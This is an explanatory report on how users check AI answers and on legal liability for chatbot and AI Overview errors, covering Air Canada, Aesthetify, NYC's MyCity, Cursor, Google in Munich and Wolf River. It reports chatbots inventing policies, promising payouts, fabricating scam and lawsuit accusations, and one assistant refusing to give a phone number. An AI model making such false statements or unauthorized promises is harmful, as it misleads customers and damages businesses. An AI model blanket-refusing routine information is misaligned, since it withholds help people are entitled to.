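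The 1% counts only clicks on cited sources, so it doesn't measure how many people check. Someone who reads a clinic's hours in an AI Overview might instead phone the clinic or open its website from the ordinary results. Many searches also aren't worth checking.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 12 students used nine chatbots and were asked to judge the accuracy of the answers. Even so, they clicked only about 12% of references on ChatGPT, which had the highest click rate, and hovered the mouse over about 22%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. The students had nothing to lose if an answer about autumn leaves was wrong, so they might check more carefully before paying a stranger.

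Better citation displays help people browse sources but do less to get them to read the sources in full. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several displays, including a sidebar, a footer and cards that appear when the user hovers over a citation. The display affected how people explored the citations, but they opened the full text less than once per round with every design.

Links can also reassure people without good reason. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not predict its accuracy. In AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, a University of Washington researcher named Shah warns that links can give "a false sense of validity." Opening the source may make a planted phone number more convincing, because the page does contain the number.

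### Do warnings help?

There is little direct evidence that warnings make people check a chatbot's claims. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) interviewed people about possible designs, such as a panel that opens beside a claim to show its source passage. Interviews can show what people find useful, but not whether they would open the panel before acting on a claim, for example by driving to a clinic.

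A general notice that AI can make mistakes probably adds little, since most Americans in the survey mentioned earlier already said it does. It also can't help a user decide which answers to check. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong. With the same notice on all of them, every answer has a 5% chance of error. If the assistant flags 20 answers, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones, a flagged answer has a 20% chance of error and an unflagged one about 1.3%. The user can then catch 4 of the 5 mistakes by checking only the 20 flagged answers.

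GDS says that GOV.UK Chat tells users when to check the original guidance, which is closer to this kind of warning. Outside assistants often fail to warn when they should. In Podqi's test, when assistants showed a risky shop, they warned the shopper away in only 9% of answers and recommended the shop in 57%.

### Who finds it hardest to check

Technical skill isn't a reliable defence. Rivlin, for example, described himself as "pretty technologically advanced." Circumstances may matter as much as skill, and fraudsters exploit them. The Apple Pay scam Graphika found targeted people who were trying to report a fraud and wanted help quickly. Hannon tried two official channels before she searched Google, so telling her to contact the airline directly would not have helped much.

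On a phone, an AI Overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more." Most of the official pages cited in Spanish answers before the American midterms were not in Spanish, which made those answers harder for Spanish-speaking voters to check. People who know little about a subject are also less likely to notice that an answer needs checking. A new carer, for example, has no reason to question a false rule about Guardian's Allowance.

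### When is a check worth two minutes?

If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the cost of checking, a check that always catches the error is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Suppose a check takes two minutes and an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Before a ten-minute round trip to a shop, the expected loss from not checking is half a minute, so a check isn't worthwhile. Before a two-hour round trip to a clinic, the expected loss is six minutes, so it is. The table shows how likely an error must be for a check to be worthwhile, with time valued at $20 an hour.

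| Decision | Loss if the answer is wrong | Check if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a nearby shop | 10 minutes | 20% |
| Drive to a distant clinic | 2 hours | 1.7% |
| Take a day off to visit an office | 8 hours | 0.4% |
| Pay $768 over the phone | $768 | 0.09% |

By this reasoning, many of the people in Pew's study were right not to click. But anyone about to call a phone number from an AI answer and give card details should check the number first, even if only one such number in a thousand is fraudulent.

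The check also has to be able to find the error. If it catches only a fraction q of errors, the condition becomes p × q × L > c. When the cited page is the planted page, q is close to zero, so there is almost no point in opening it. Aurascape advises people to confirm numbers on the company's official website or app. That is good advice when the number is listed there, but Rivlin had already looked in the app and not found one.

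False denials are the hardest case for the user. If the carer values the two minutes it takes to check at 50p, checking a £1,040 benefit is worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds about 1 in 2,000. But she doesn't know what she would lose, and accepting an answer that leaves her nothing to do doesn't feel like a decision.

Checking everything would remove much of the reason to use an assistant. If finding a clinic's hours on its website takes three minutes and asking an assistant takes half a minute, the assistant saves two and a half minutes, and a two-minute check uses up 80% of that. Checking a phone number can eliminate the saving entirely, because it means looking up the number on the company's website.

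When Gizmodo asked Perplexity for Emirates' phone number, it refused to give one, even when pressed, and sent the reporter to the airline's website. Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, told The Washington Post that users would be safer if Google didn't show AI Overviews for business phone numbers. Users lose little from this when a company has a clear contact page. But an assistant that did the same for every question about hours, prices and eligibility would do little more than send users to websites they could have reached faster themselves.

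Users also repeat one another's checks. If a thousand people each take two minutes to confirm the same clinic's closing time, together they spend 33 hours on something one phone call could settle.

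## Who pays when an organization's own chatbot is wrong?

A company whose chatbot misleads a customer usually has to pay if the customer pursues a claim. Courts and regulators have so far treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own statements, like any other text on its website. Few cases have reached a decision, though, and most losses are too small for anyone to pursue.

### What Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger

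The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to its chatbot, someone who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

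The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated the opposite, that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

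Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives," including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, that would also excuse the airline when a human employee gave wrong information over the phone. The tribunal said the argument amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," a phrase that Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) wrongly attributes to the airline. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

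### How Moffatt proved the claim

Negligent misrepresentation is a civil wrong in which one person carelessly makes a false or misleading statement and another loses out by relying on it. Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term, but Rivers found that the complaint fitted it. A claimant has to show that five things are more likely true than not:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did because it was selling Moffatt a service.
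2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
3. The company made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt booked, kept a screenshot and applied well within the 90 days.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

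The finding of negligence rests on little evidence. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no evidence of testing or monitoring to weigh. A company that could show careful testing might argue that it met the standard of care despite the error.

Rivers reasoned that Moffatt could rely on the chatbot because a customer had no way to know which part of Air Canada's website was right. The airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. This reasoning depends on both statements coming from the same company, so it would not help a passenger who read the false refund rule in ChatGPT and then blamed Air Canada.

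### How the award was calculated

Rivers took $380 as the bereavement fare each way. An Air Canada agent had quoted roughly that figure to Moffatt by phone, and the airline, which knew the real fare, gave no evidence of a different one. Rivers then added the taxes and airport charges that Moffatt would have paid on the cheaper tickets. Added correctly, the tribunal's own figures, in Canadian dollars, give this result:

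| Flight | Price paid | Price at the bereavement fare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | $794.98 | $464.23 | $330.75 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | $845.38 | $505.25 | $340.13 |
| Both | $1,640.36 | $969.48 | $670.88 |

The tribunal awarded $650.88, which was $20 too little because of two arithmetic errors. It added the two prices paid as $1,630.36, which was $10 too low, and put the first bereavement price at $474.23, which was $10 too high. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

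### What the ruling leaves open

*Moffatt* does not bind any court, and Business Law Today, an American legal publication, points out that it is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), an email discussion among legal scholars, Steve Hedley calls the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem rather superficial. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman treats it as a small step from earlier law on automated tools that follow fixed programs.

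The ruling also does not settle whether a company can protect itself by contract. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal a copy. Another scholar in the email discussion wondered whether the terms included an entire agreement clause, which limits the agreement to the written contract, and whether such a clause could be enforced against a consumer.

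### A German clinic's invented specialists

A higher court reached a similar result in May 2026, and its ruling did not depend on a customer having lost money. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors, both doctors, are known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the company's chatbot answered that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed the training. In response to two further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

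Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which did not contain the false titles. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were still the company's own commercial conduct, because the company used the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers. The court compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a user's entries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated the documents such software produces as the operator's own conduct, even though no person approves each one.

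After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify switched off its chatbot, instructed it to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that blocked the German word for specialist. The court took these quick repairs as proof that the company controlled the chatbot and could have prevented the error before launch. A company in that position still has good reason to fix its chatbot, because every further false answer could mislead another patient.

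The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation. Aesthetify must also pay the legal costs and €260 for the warning letter. No patient received anything, since none was part of the case. The court did not decide whether the result would change if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German rulings as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were careful. That description fits the German ruling better, because Moffatt had to prove negligence in the Canadian case. The Hamm court found it unnecessary to decide whether Aesthetify had been careful, though it added that the company had not been. DLA Piper also states in its headline that the court held the doctors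 liable, but the defendant was their company.

As of June 2026, the judgment could still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). It could influence other EU countries, though their courts do not have to follow it, because the Hamm court found its interpretation consistent with the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, on which those countries base their own consumer laws.

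### British guidance and American statutes

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has taken much the same position without waiting for a case. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Businesses must avoid misleading customers through what the agent says or leaves out. Those that break consumer law could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that the guidance is not legally binding, so a British court could disagree with it.

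DLA Piper had found no similar decision in the United States by June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far other people were at fault. A Californian company could therefore try to argue that the customer should have checked the chatbot's answer.

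Utah strengthened its rules in 2025. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* reports that a chatbot giving legal, financial or medical advice must tell users at the start that it is a machine, and other chatbots must do so when asked. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

### A $3,000 promise in Utah

A chatbot can also appear to make a deal. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes the case of Robert Brown, a Utah homeowner with a failing air conditioner and a Choice Home Warranty policy. Brown turned down a first offer that would have cost him $1,800. He then asked in the company's chat window for the maximum payout of $3,000 to buy and install a new unit himself. The reply agreed to "the payout option of $3,000.00 as per your request."

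When the money did not arrive, Brown phoned the company. A representative said the chat was an AI that had been running for about a week and was "miscommunicating to people." The company refused to pay. Katie Hass, director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices, but her agency did not investigate. Choice Home Warranty paid after KSL's reporter contacted it.

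No court decided whether the chat had created a contract, though the answer could have greatly affected the damages. Damages for misrepresentation put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, whereas damages for breach of contract give the customer the value of what the company promised. For Moffatt, the two amounts were about the same, because the tribunal awarded the discount the chatbot had described. Brown had rejected the first offer before the chatbot agreed to his own offer. Unless he had bought a new unit in the meantime, he had lost little more than time because of the false statement, while a contract would have been worth $3,000.

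A company would have a better argument against a customer who tricked its chatbot into an absurd deal, such as a new air conditioner for a dollar, because the customer would know the offer was a mistake. Brown asked for an amount he understood to be the maximum under his policy and believed he was dealing with a person.

### Cursor's one-device rule

Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor, mainly lost goodwill when its support chatbot invented a rule. In April 2025, some users found that switching between computers logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that one of them wrote to customer support and received a reply from "Sam", an AI. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports that Sam told the user Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature," a rule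 that did not exist.

The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling. A company representative corrected it about three hours later, when the story was already spreading widely. The number who actually cancelled is unknown. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations but cites only reports of them, and eWeek mentions users who threatened to cancel.

Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, apologized. He said the company had refunded the developer who raised the problem and now labelled AI replies to support emails, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The logouts came from a software fault that appeared on slow connections.

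The false rule denied Cursor's customers something they had already paid for, which gave them a reason to leave. A legal claim would have been hard to bring, because a user who believed the rule and cancelled would have lost perhaps a few days of service. The error also became known unusually fast for a false denial, because customers compared their experiences online.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

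Citizens who rely on a government's chatbot may have less protection than a company's customers. In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, which drew on more than 2,000 city web pages to help business owners understand the city's rules. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) lists some of its false answers: that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

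Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the city chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to the Associated Press report *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (Fortune, 2024). Before the errors became public, a city commissioner had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government."

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible cut in a budget with a $12 billion gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By February 4, 2026, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended."

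The Markup's reports describe tests by journalists and readers, not businesses that got into trouble by following the chatbot's advice. Such a business would have had trouble holding the city to that advice. Equitable estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement another person relied on, but New York courts rarely apply it against municipalities. New York Appellate Digest's *Promise Made or Advice Given by a Municipal Employee* summarizes a foreclosure case in which the plaintiff blamed a missed deadline on a municipal employee's promise to hold some papers. The court ruled that a municipal employee's promise or advice does not create estoppel.

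If a city employee's promise does not bind the city, a chatbot's answer probably does not either, though no reported ruling on New York's MyCity chatbot has decided this. The CMA treats a chatbot like an employee, which helps a company's customers because companies are responsible for their employees. In New York, the same comparison could leave a citizen who relied on a wrong answer with no remedy.

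Even a successful estoppel argument would restrain only the city. A waiter could still demand back any tips the restaurant owner had taken, so the owner would bear the cost of the chatbot's mistake.

### Do disclaimers protect the organization?

None of these decisions addresses the effect of a clear, prominent warning. *Moffatt* mentions no warning on the chatbot, and Aesthetify argued that people generally know AI makes mistakes. The Hamm court rejected that argument, finding that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than people. It added that Aesthetify would be unlikely to have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots' answers.

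A warning would probably matter most in a negligence claim, because the customer must have reasonably relied on the answer. A general notice such as "This assistant may make mistakes" is a weak defence because it doesn't identify which answers to check. "Confirm refund rules with an agent before you buy" is stronger because passengers who read it know what to do before they lose any money. But passengers who follow that advice take up staff time that the chatbot was meant to save.

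The MyCity chatbot shows how a warning can fail. After The Markup's first report, the city added a notice telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered yes. The city later required visitors to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. A court might give more weight to that acceptance than to a line of small print.

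The CMA asks businesses both to tell customers when they are talking to a machine and to give them correct answers. If Choice Home Warranty had labelled its chat as AI, Brown might have phoned to confirm the payout, but the label alone would not have told him whether the company meant to pay.

### Why small losses go unpaid

Moffatt's claim took about 15 months from the first refund request to the decision, over a loss of several hundred dollars. Most customers would have given up. Suppose a claim takes ten hours of the customer's time, valued at $20 an hour, and has an 80% chance of success. The customer also pays a $125 fee and gets it back only by winning. The claim is worth making if the loss, L, satisfies:

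0.8 × L > $200 + 0.2 × $125

Suing is worthwhile only if the loss is more than about $281. A patient who spends $40 on a taxi because a clinic's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours has no reason to sue, even with an excellent case. If 500 patients make the same trip and five of them complain and get their money back, the clinic pays $200 of a $20,000 loss.

The company can also save money by settling with the few customers who persist. Air Canada could have settled Moffatt's claim in February 2023, when its representative admitted the mistake, for about what it eventually had to pay. A refund then would have produced no published decision, so nobody can tell from published cases how often companies settle.

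Consumer associations and regulators can act where individual customers don't, because they do not need to find someone with a large loss. Verbraucherzentrale NRW could sue over three answers even though no patient was known to have lost money because of them. An order to stop protects future patients but does not refund earlier ones.

Brown was paid after a television reporter took up his case. The representative had told him the chatbot was miscommunicating with people generally, so other customers may have received similar promises that week. KSL does not report whether any of them were paid.

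## Can an organization hold an outside assistant's maker liable?

An organization can sometimes hold an outside assistant's maker liable, but mainly for statements that damage its reputation, such as a false accusation of fraud. Courts in Munich and Hamburg have ordered makers to stop repeating such statements. Similar American lawsuits are at an early stage, and no court appears to have awarded an organization damages. An organization will rarely have a claim over a more ordinary error, such as a wrong closing time.

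Moffatt had a claim against Air Canada after relying on its chatbot and losing money. A clinic that ChatGPT misdescribes is harmed by what patients do after reading the false statement, not by its own reliance on it, so it needs a kind of claim that covers false statements made to other people.

### Defamation and injurious falsehood

Defamation means making a false statement to other people that harms someone's reputation. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware court opinion, lists five things that a claimant there has to allege:

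1. The statement is defamatory, which means roughly that it would make people think less of the claimant.
2. The defendant published it to at least one other person.
3. It refers to the claimant.
4. The other person would understand that it is defamatory.
5. It caused an injury.

The defendant must also have been at fault. Public figures in the United States have to prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An ordinary business usually has to prove only negligence.

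Injurious falsehood covers false statements that damage a business even if they leave its reputation intact. In the English case *Ratcliffe v Evans* (1892), a newspaper had to pay an engineer after wrongly reporting that his firm had closed. The claimant generally has to prove that the statement was false, that the defendant knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused financial loss.

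| False statement | Defamation | Injurious falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher runs a subscription scam | Likely | Possible, with proof of knowledge or recklessness and of lost sales |
| A clinic has closed for good | Unlikely, because closing is not shameful | Possible, if the maker ignored a warning and the clinic can prove lost income |
| A clinic closes at four, when it really closes at six | No | Possible in theory, but the loss is small and hard to prove |
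| A gym gives students 20% off | No | Unlikely, because the claim attracts customers |

An invented student discount fails the first test for defamation because offering one wouldn't make people think less of a gym. The gym could argue that it looks dishonest when it refuses to honour the offer, as Stefanina's did to some angry customers, but that impression comes from the refusal rather than the assistant's answer.

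A wrong closing time fits injurious falsehood a little better, but fault and loss are hard to prove. An assistant's maker normally doesn't know a clinic's hours, so it can't know that an answer about them is false until somebody complains. If the error drives away four patients a month, worth $50 each, the clinic loses $2,400 a year. A lawyer would probably charge more than that, and the clinic would have to find evidence about patients who never came.

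### What Google's AI Overviews claimed about two publishers

The most detailed ruling against an assistant's maker is LG München I (2026), a May 28, 2026 judgment of the Munich Regional Court I. The claimants were a publishing house that has 12 imprints and runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines as GeraMond.

On January 20, 2026, a search for the shop's name plus "Betrugsmasche," German for "scam," produced an AI Overview that described the shop as known for dubious practices. According to the text, the shop lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, often changed its name, and ignored letters. The Overview then advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful.

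Six days later, the same search produced a different text with the new accusation that the company billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls many of them could not remember. Google's system had mixed up the publishers with other firms. Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

On February 2 the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious company.

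The publishers asked for an interim injunction, a quick provisional order that a German court can grant on evidence such as sworn statements. Google relied on a rule that Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had applied to search engines in 2018. Under this rule, a search engine that just helps users find other people's pages is liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation.

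Google argued that the publishers' complaint did not show an obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected to the other firms. It also pointed to real customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and poor service. Finally, it argued that there was nothing left to prohibit because the text had changed.

### Three reasons for treating the text as Google's own

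The court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements, so the rule for search engines did not apply. It gave three main reasons.

The first was that the Overviews answered the question in their own words and structure. They first confirmed the accusation, then listed the features of the supposed scam, and finished with advice. None of the linked pages was arranged this way. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the results.

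The court gave the most weight to its second reason, that the Overviews contained claims found in none of the sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequently changing their names.

The third reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had not made the false claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, a company would have no remedy against a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove.

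The first of these reasons could make a maker responsible for nearly everything its assistant writes, because assistants write almost every answer in their own words. The other two apply only when an answer goes beyond its sources. A higher court could therefore agree with the result but limit the rule to fabricated claims.

The Munich court also explained why the Federal Court of Justice's 2018 ruling did not help Google. That ruling protected search engines partly because people cannot use the internet sensibly without them, and partly because their operators cannot investigate every page they list. The Munich court reasoned that AI Overviews are a convenience, that ordinary links already make the web usable, and that Google could compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. It did not decide whether Google must make this comparison before anyone complains, because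 the publishers had complained and Google still had not made it.

### Can the maker argue that users should check?

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it by doing more research. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers. A headline that makes complete sense on its own can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page.

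The court found that the Overviews could be understood on their own and contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check them. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link. Pew found that users rarely click the cited sources, which supports the court's view of how people read these summaries.

Under this reasoning, a warning could still help the maker somewhat. As with an organization's own chatbot, a warning about the specific claim would probably help more than a general notice, but the court's main objection was that Google had made the false statement at all.

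### What the publishers could and could not stop

The court treated "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion. German law strongly protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one received little protection because it rested on a false connection with other firms. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

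The other accusations were mostly claims of fact, and because they were damaging, Google had to show that they were true. The court held that customer reviews by unknown users do not show that the complaints in them are accurate, and that Google had turned those complaints into its own assertions.

This part of the LG München I ruling applies to more than fabricated claims. Suppose three reviewers complain that a shop never answered their letters, and an AI Overview states that the shop ignores letters. The claim has a source, but the Overview presents an allegation as a fact. Writing "three reviewers complain that the shop did not reply" would be more accurate and probably safer for Google.

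The publishers lost two of their claims, which concerned a statement that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it true, so the publishers had to prove it false, and their sworn statement did not address it. An organization that objects to a harmless-sounding error may face the same burden. A clinic could easily swear that it has no walk-in service, but it would still have to persuade a court that the error harmed its standing as a business.

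The publishers also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and engaged in debt collection. The court found that neither Overview contained this claim and treated it as a conclusion readers might draw. That seems to be a mistake, because the first Overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends by describing a well-known scheme involving both practices.

The court's decision rests on the principle that German law prohibits an unstated accusation only if it is a factual claim that readers can hardly avoid inferring. A gym would therefore have trouble arguing that a chatbot's false claim about a student discount implies that the gym is dishonest.

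Google had to stop making the remaining claims or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The text had changed, but this did not satisfy the court because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again and had not signed a binding promise to stop. Google had to pay 80% of both the court costs and the publishers' legal fees. Each publisher had to pay 10% of both the court costs and Google's legal fees.

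Xpert.Digital quotes a response to the ruling, apparently from Google: "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal." Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the injunction as in force, and no appeal decision appears to be public.

### Other German rulings

A Hamburg court had reached a similar conclusion eight months earlier, in an order from September 23, 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025). The case concerned a public post on the social network X by Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI. On August 6, a user's post had prompted Grok to list German organizations that supposedly depended on government money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, and attributed a high share of its funding to the federal government.

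Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. Because the claim was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that the claim was true, but it offered no evidence. The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on its account. It also found that users would take them as factual, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts. The claim about Campact was much milder than an accusation of fraud, which suggests that German law can cover some everyday misstatements about how an organization works. But the reasoning is only a few paragraphs long, and xAI did not contest the facts, so the order provides less guidance than the Munich judgment.

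The idea that a company is responsible for what its automated systems publish is older than AI Overviews. In 2024 the Kiel Regional Court held a business-information website responsible for falsely reporting that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The website compiled its reports automatically, but the court still treated this one as the website's own statement.

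A Frankfurt court considered a different kind of claim in September 2025. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court accepted in principle that an objectively false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct another business, but dismissed the case because the Overview was not false. An obstruction claim might suit an organization that loses customers because of an error but suffers no damage to its reputation, though the Frankfurt case did not test this.

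Google won a case in Berlin four days after it lost in Munich. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, a perfume company objected that AI Overviews mentioned its brands alongside cheaper "scent twins" and linked to their sellers. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. Users could see that the text was a search feature based on other websites, and each statement had a supporting link.

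SKW Schwarz considers the Munich and Berlin decisions compatible because both courts asked whether the text looked like a search result or an independent statement. The courts also applied different laws. A company can make its own statement about a perfume without using the brand to sell anything. The Berlin ruling is still useful to Google because it suggests an Overview is legally safer the more closely it follows its sources.

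### Wolf River Electric v. Google

The leading American case about a business is Wolf River Electric's lawsuit over a false statement that the attorney general had taken legal action against it. The complaint attached to its *Summons* (2025) gives only the company's side, and no court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

Wolf River alleges that its employees found the false claim around September 2, 2024. The Overview linked to four pages. Two of them, a publication by the attorney general and a local news report, described a 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies, and neither mentioned Wolf River. The other two were a customer review and a newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales.

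In its complaint, Wolf River denies that the newspaper article mentions any lawsuit against it, but does not deny that the article mentions the company. If the article contains real complaints about Wolf River, Google could argue that some customers left because of accurate reporting. That would not excuse the invented lawsuit, but it could reduce the damages.

Other searches allegedly produced different versions. One Overview dated the lawsuit to March 2024 and described Wolf River as a solar lender, though the company does not make loans. Another implied that Wolf River had a part in settlements that returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Some Overviews suggested contacting the attorney general, and Wolf River alleges that several customers then filed complaints.

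The complaint lists these lost deals, all from nine days in March 2025:

| Date | Lost deal | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Solar contract | $39,680 |
| March 4 | Solar proposal that the customer refused | $26,400 |
| March 5 | Large solar contract | $150,000 |
| March 11 | Solar and lighting projects for a nonprofit | $174,044 |
| Total | | $390,124 |

The total is slightly higher than the $388,000 in press reports, and it includes a proposal the customer never accepted. It also counts the full price of each deal rather than the profit. If Wolf River keeps 20% of the price after paying for panels and labour, it lost about $78,000 in profit on these deals.

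The company has claimed far more elsewhere. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that the company told Google it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The four customers in the table were worth an average of about $97,500 each, so a $24.7 million loss would mean losing about 250 similar customers, even if the full price of each sale counted as a loss. The complaint does not itemize any lost sales from 2024.

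The $24.7 million figure helped Wolf River keep the case in Minnesota state court. Google wanted to move it to federal court, which is possible when more than $75,000 is at stake, but a defendant must ask within 30 days of learning that the amount is that high. Wolf River's letter stating the loss reached Google on March 14, 2025, and Google did not ask until June 9. On January 9, 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court. The judge did not decide whether Google was liable, and no later ruling appears to be public.

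Google has said publicly that it acted quickly once it learned of the problem, which could matter if the case is decided on negligence. But Wolf River alleges that the false text was still online when it sued, six months after its employees first found it.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, Wolf River's claim is considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company does not seem to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports at least six American lawsuits over AI defamation in about two years.

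### Disclaimers, fault and publication in American courts

Two people have also sued Google over false accusations, and their cases raise the same questions of proof as an organization's would. Robby Starbuck, an activist, alleges that Google's assistants falsely connected him with crimes including sexual assault. On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could succeed.

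James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued Google in Illinois after its AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene filed an amended complaint in October.

Neither court accepted Google's disclaimers as a reason to end the case early. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) describes an Illinois brief, evidently in Keene's case, in which Google argued that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. The judge found that whether a disclaimer had appeared was in dispute. Adams likewise had no evidence of which warnings Starbuck's readers had seen.

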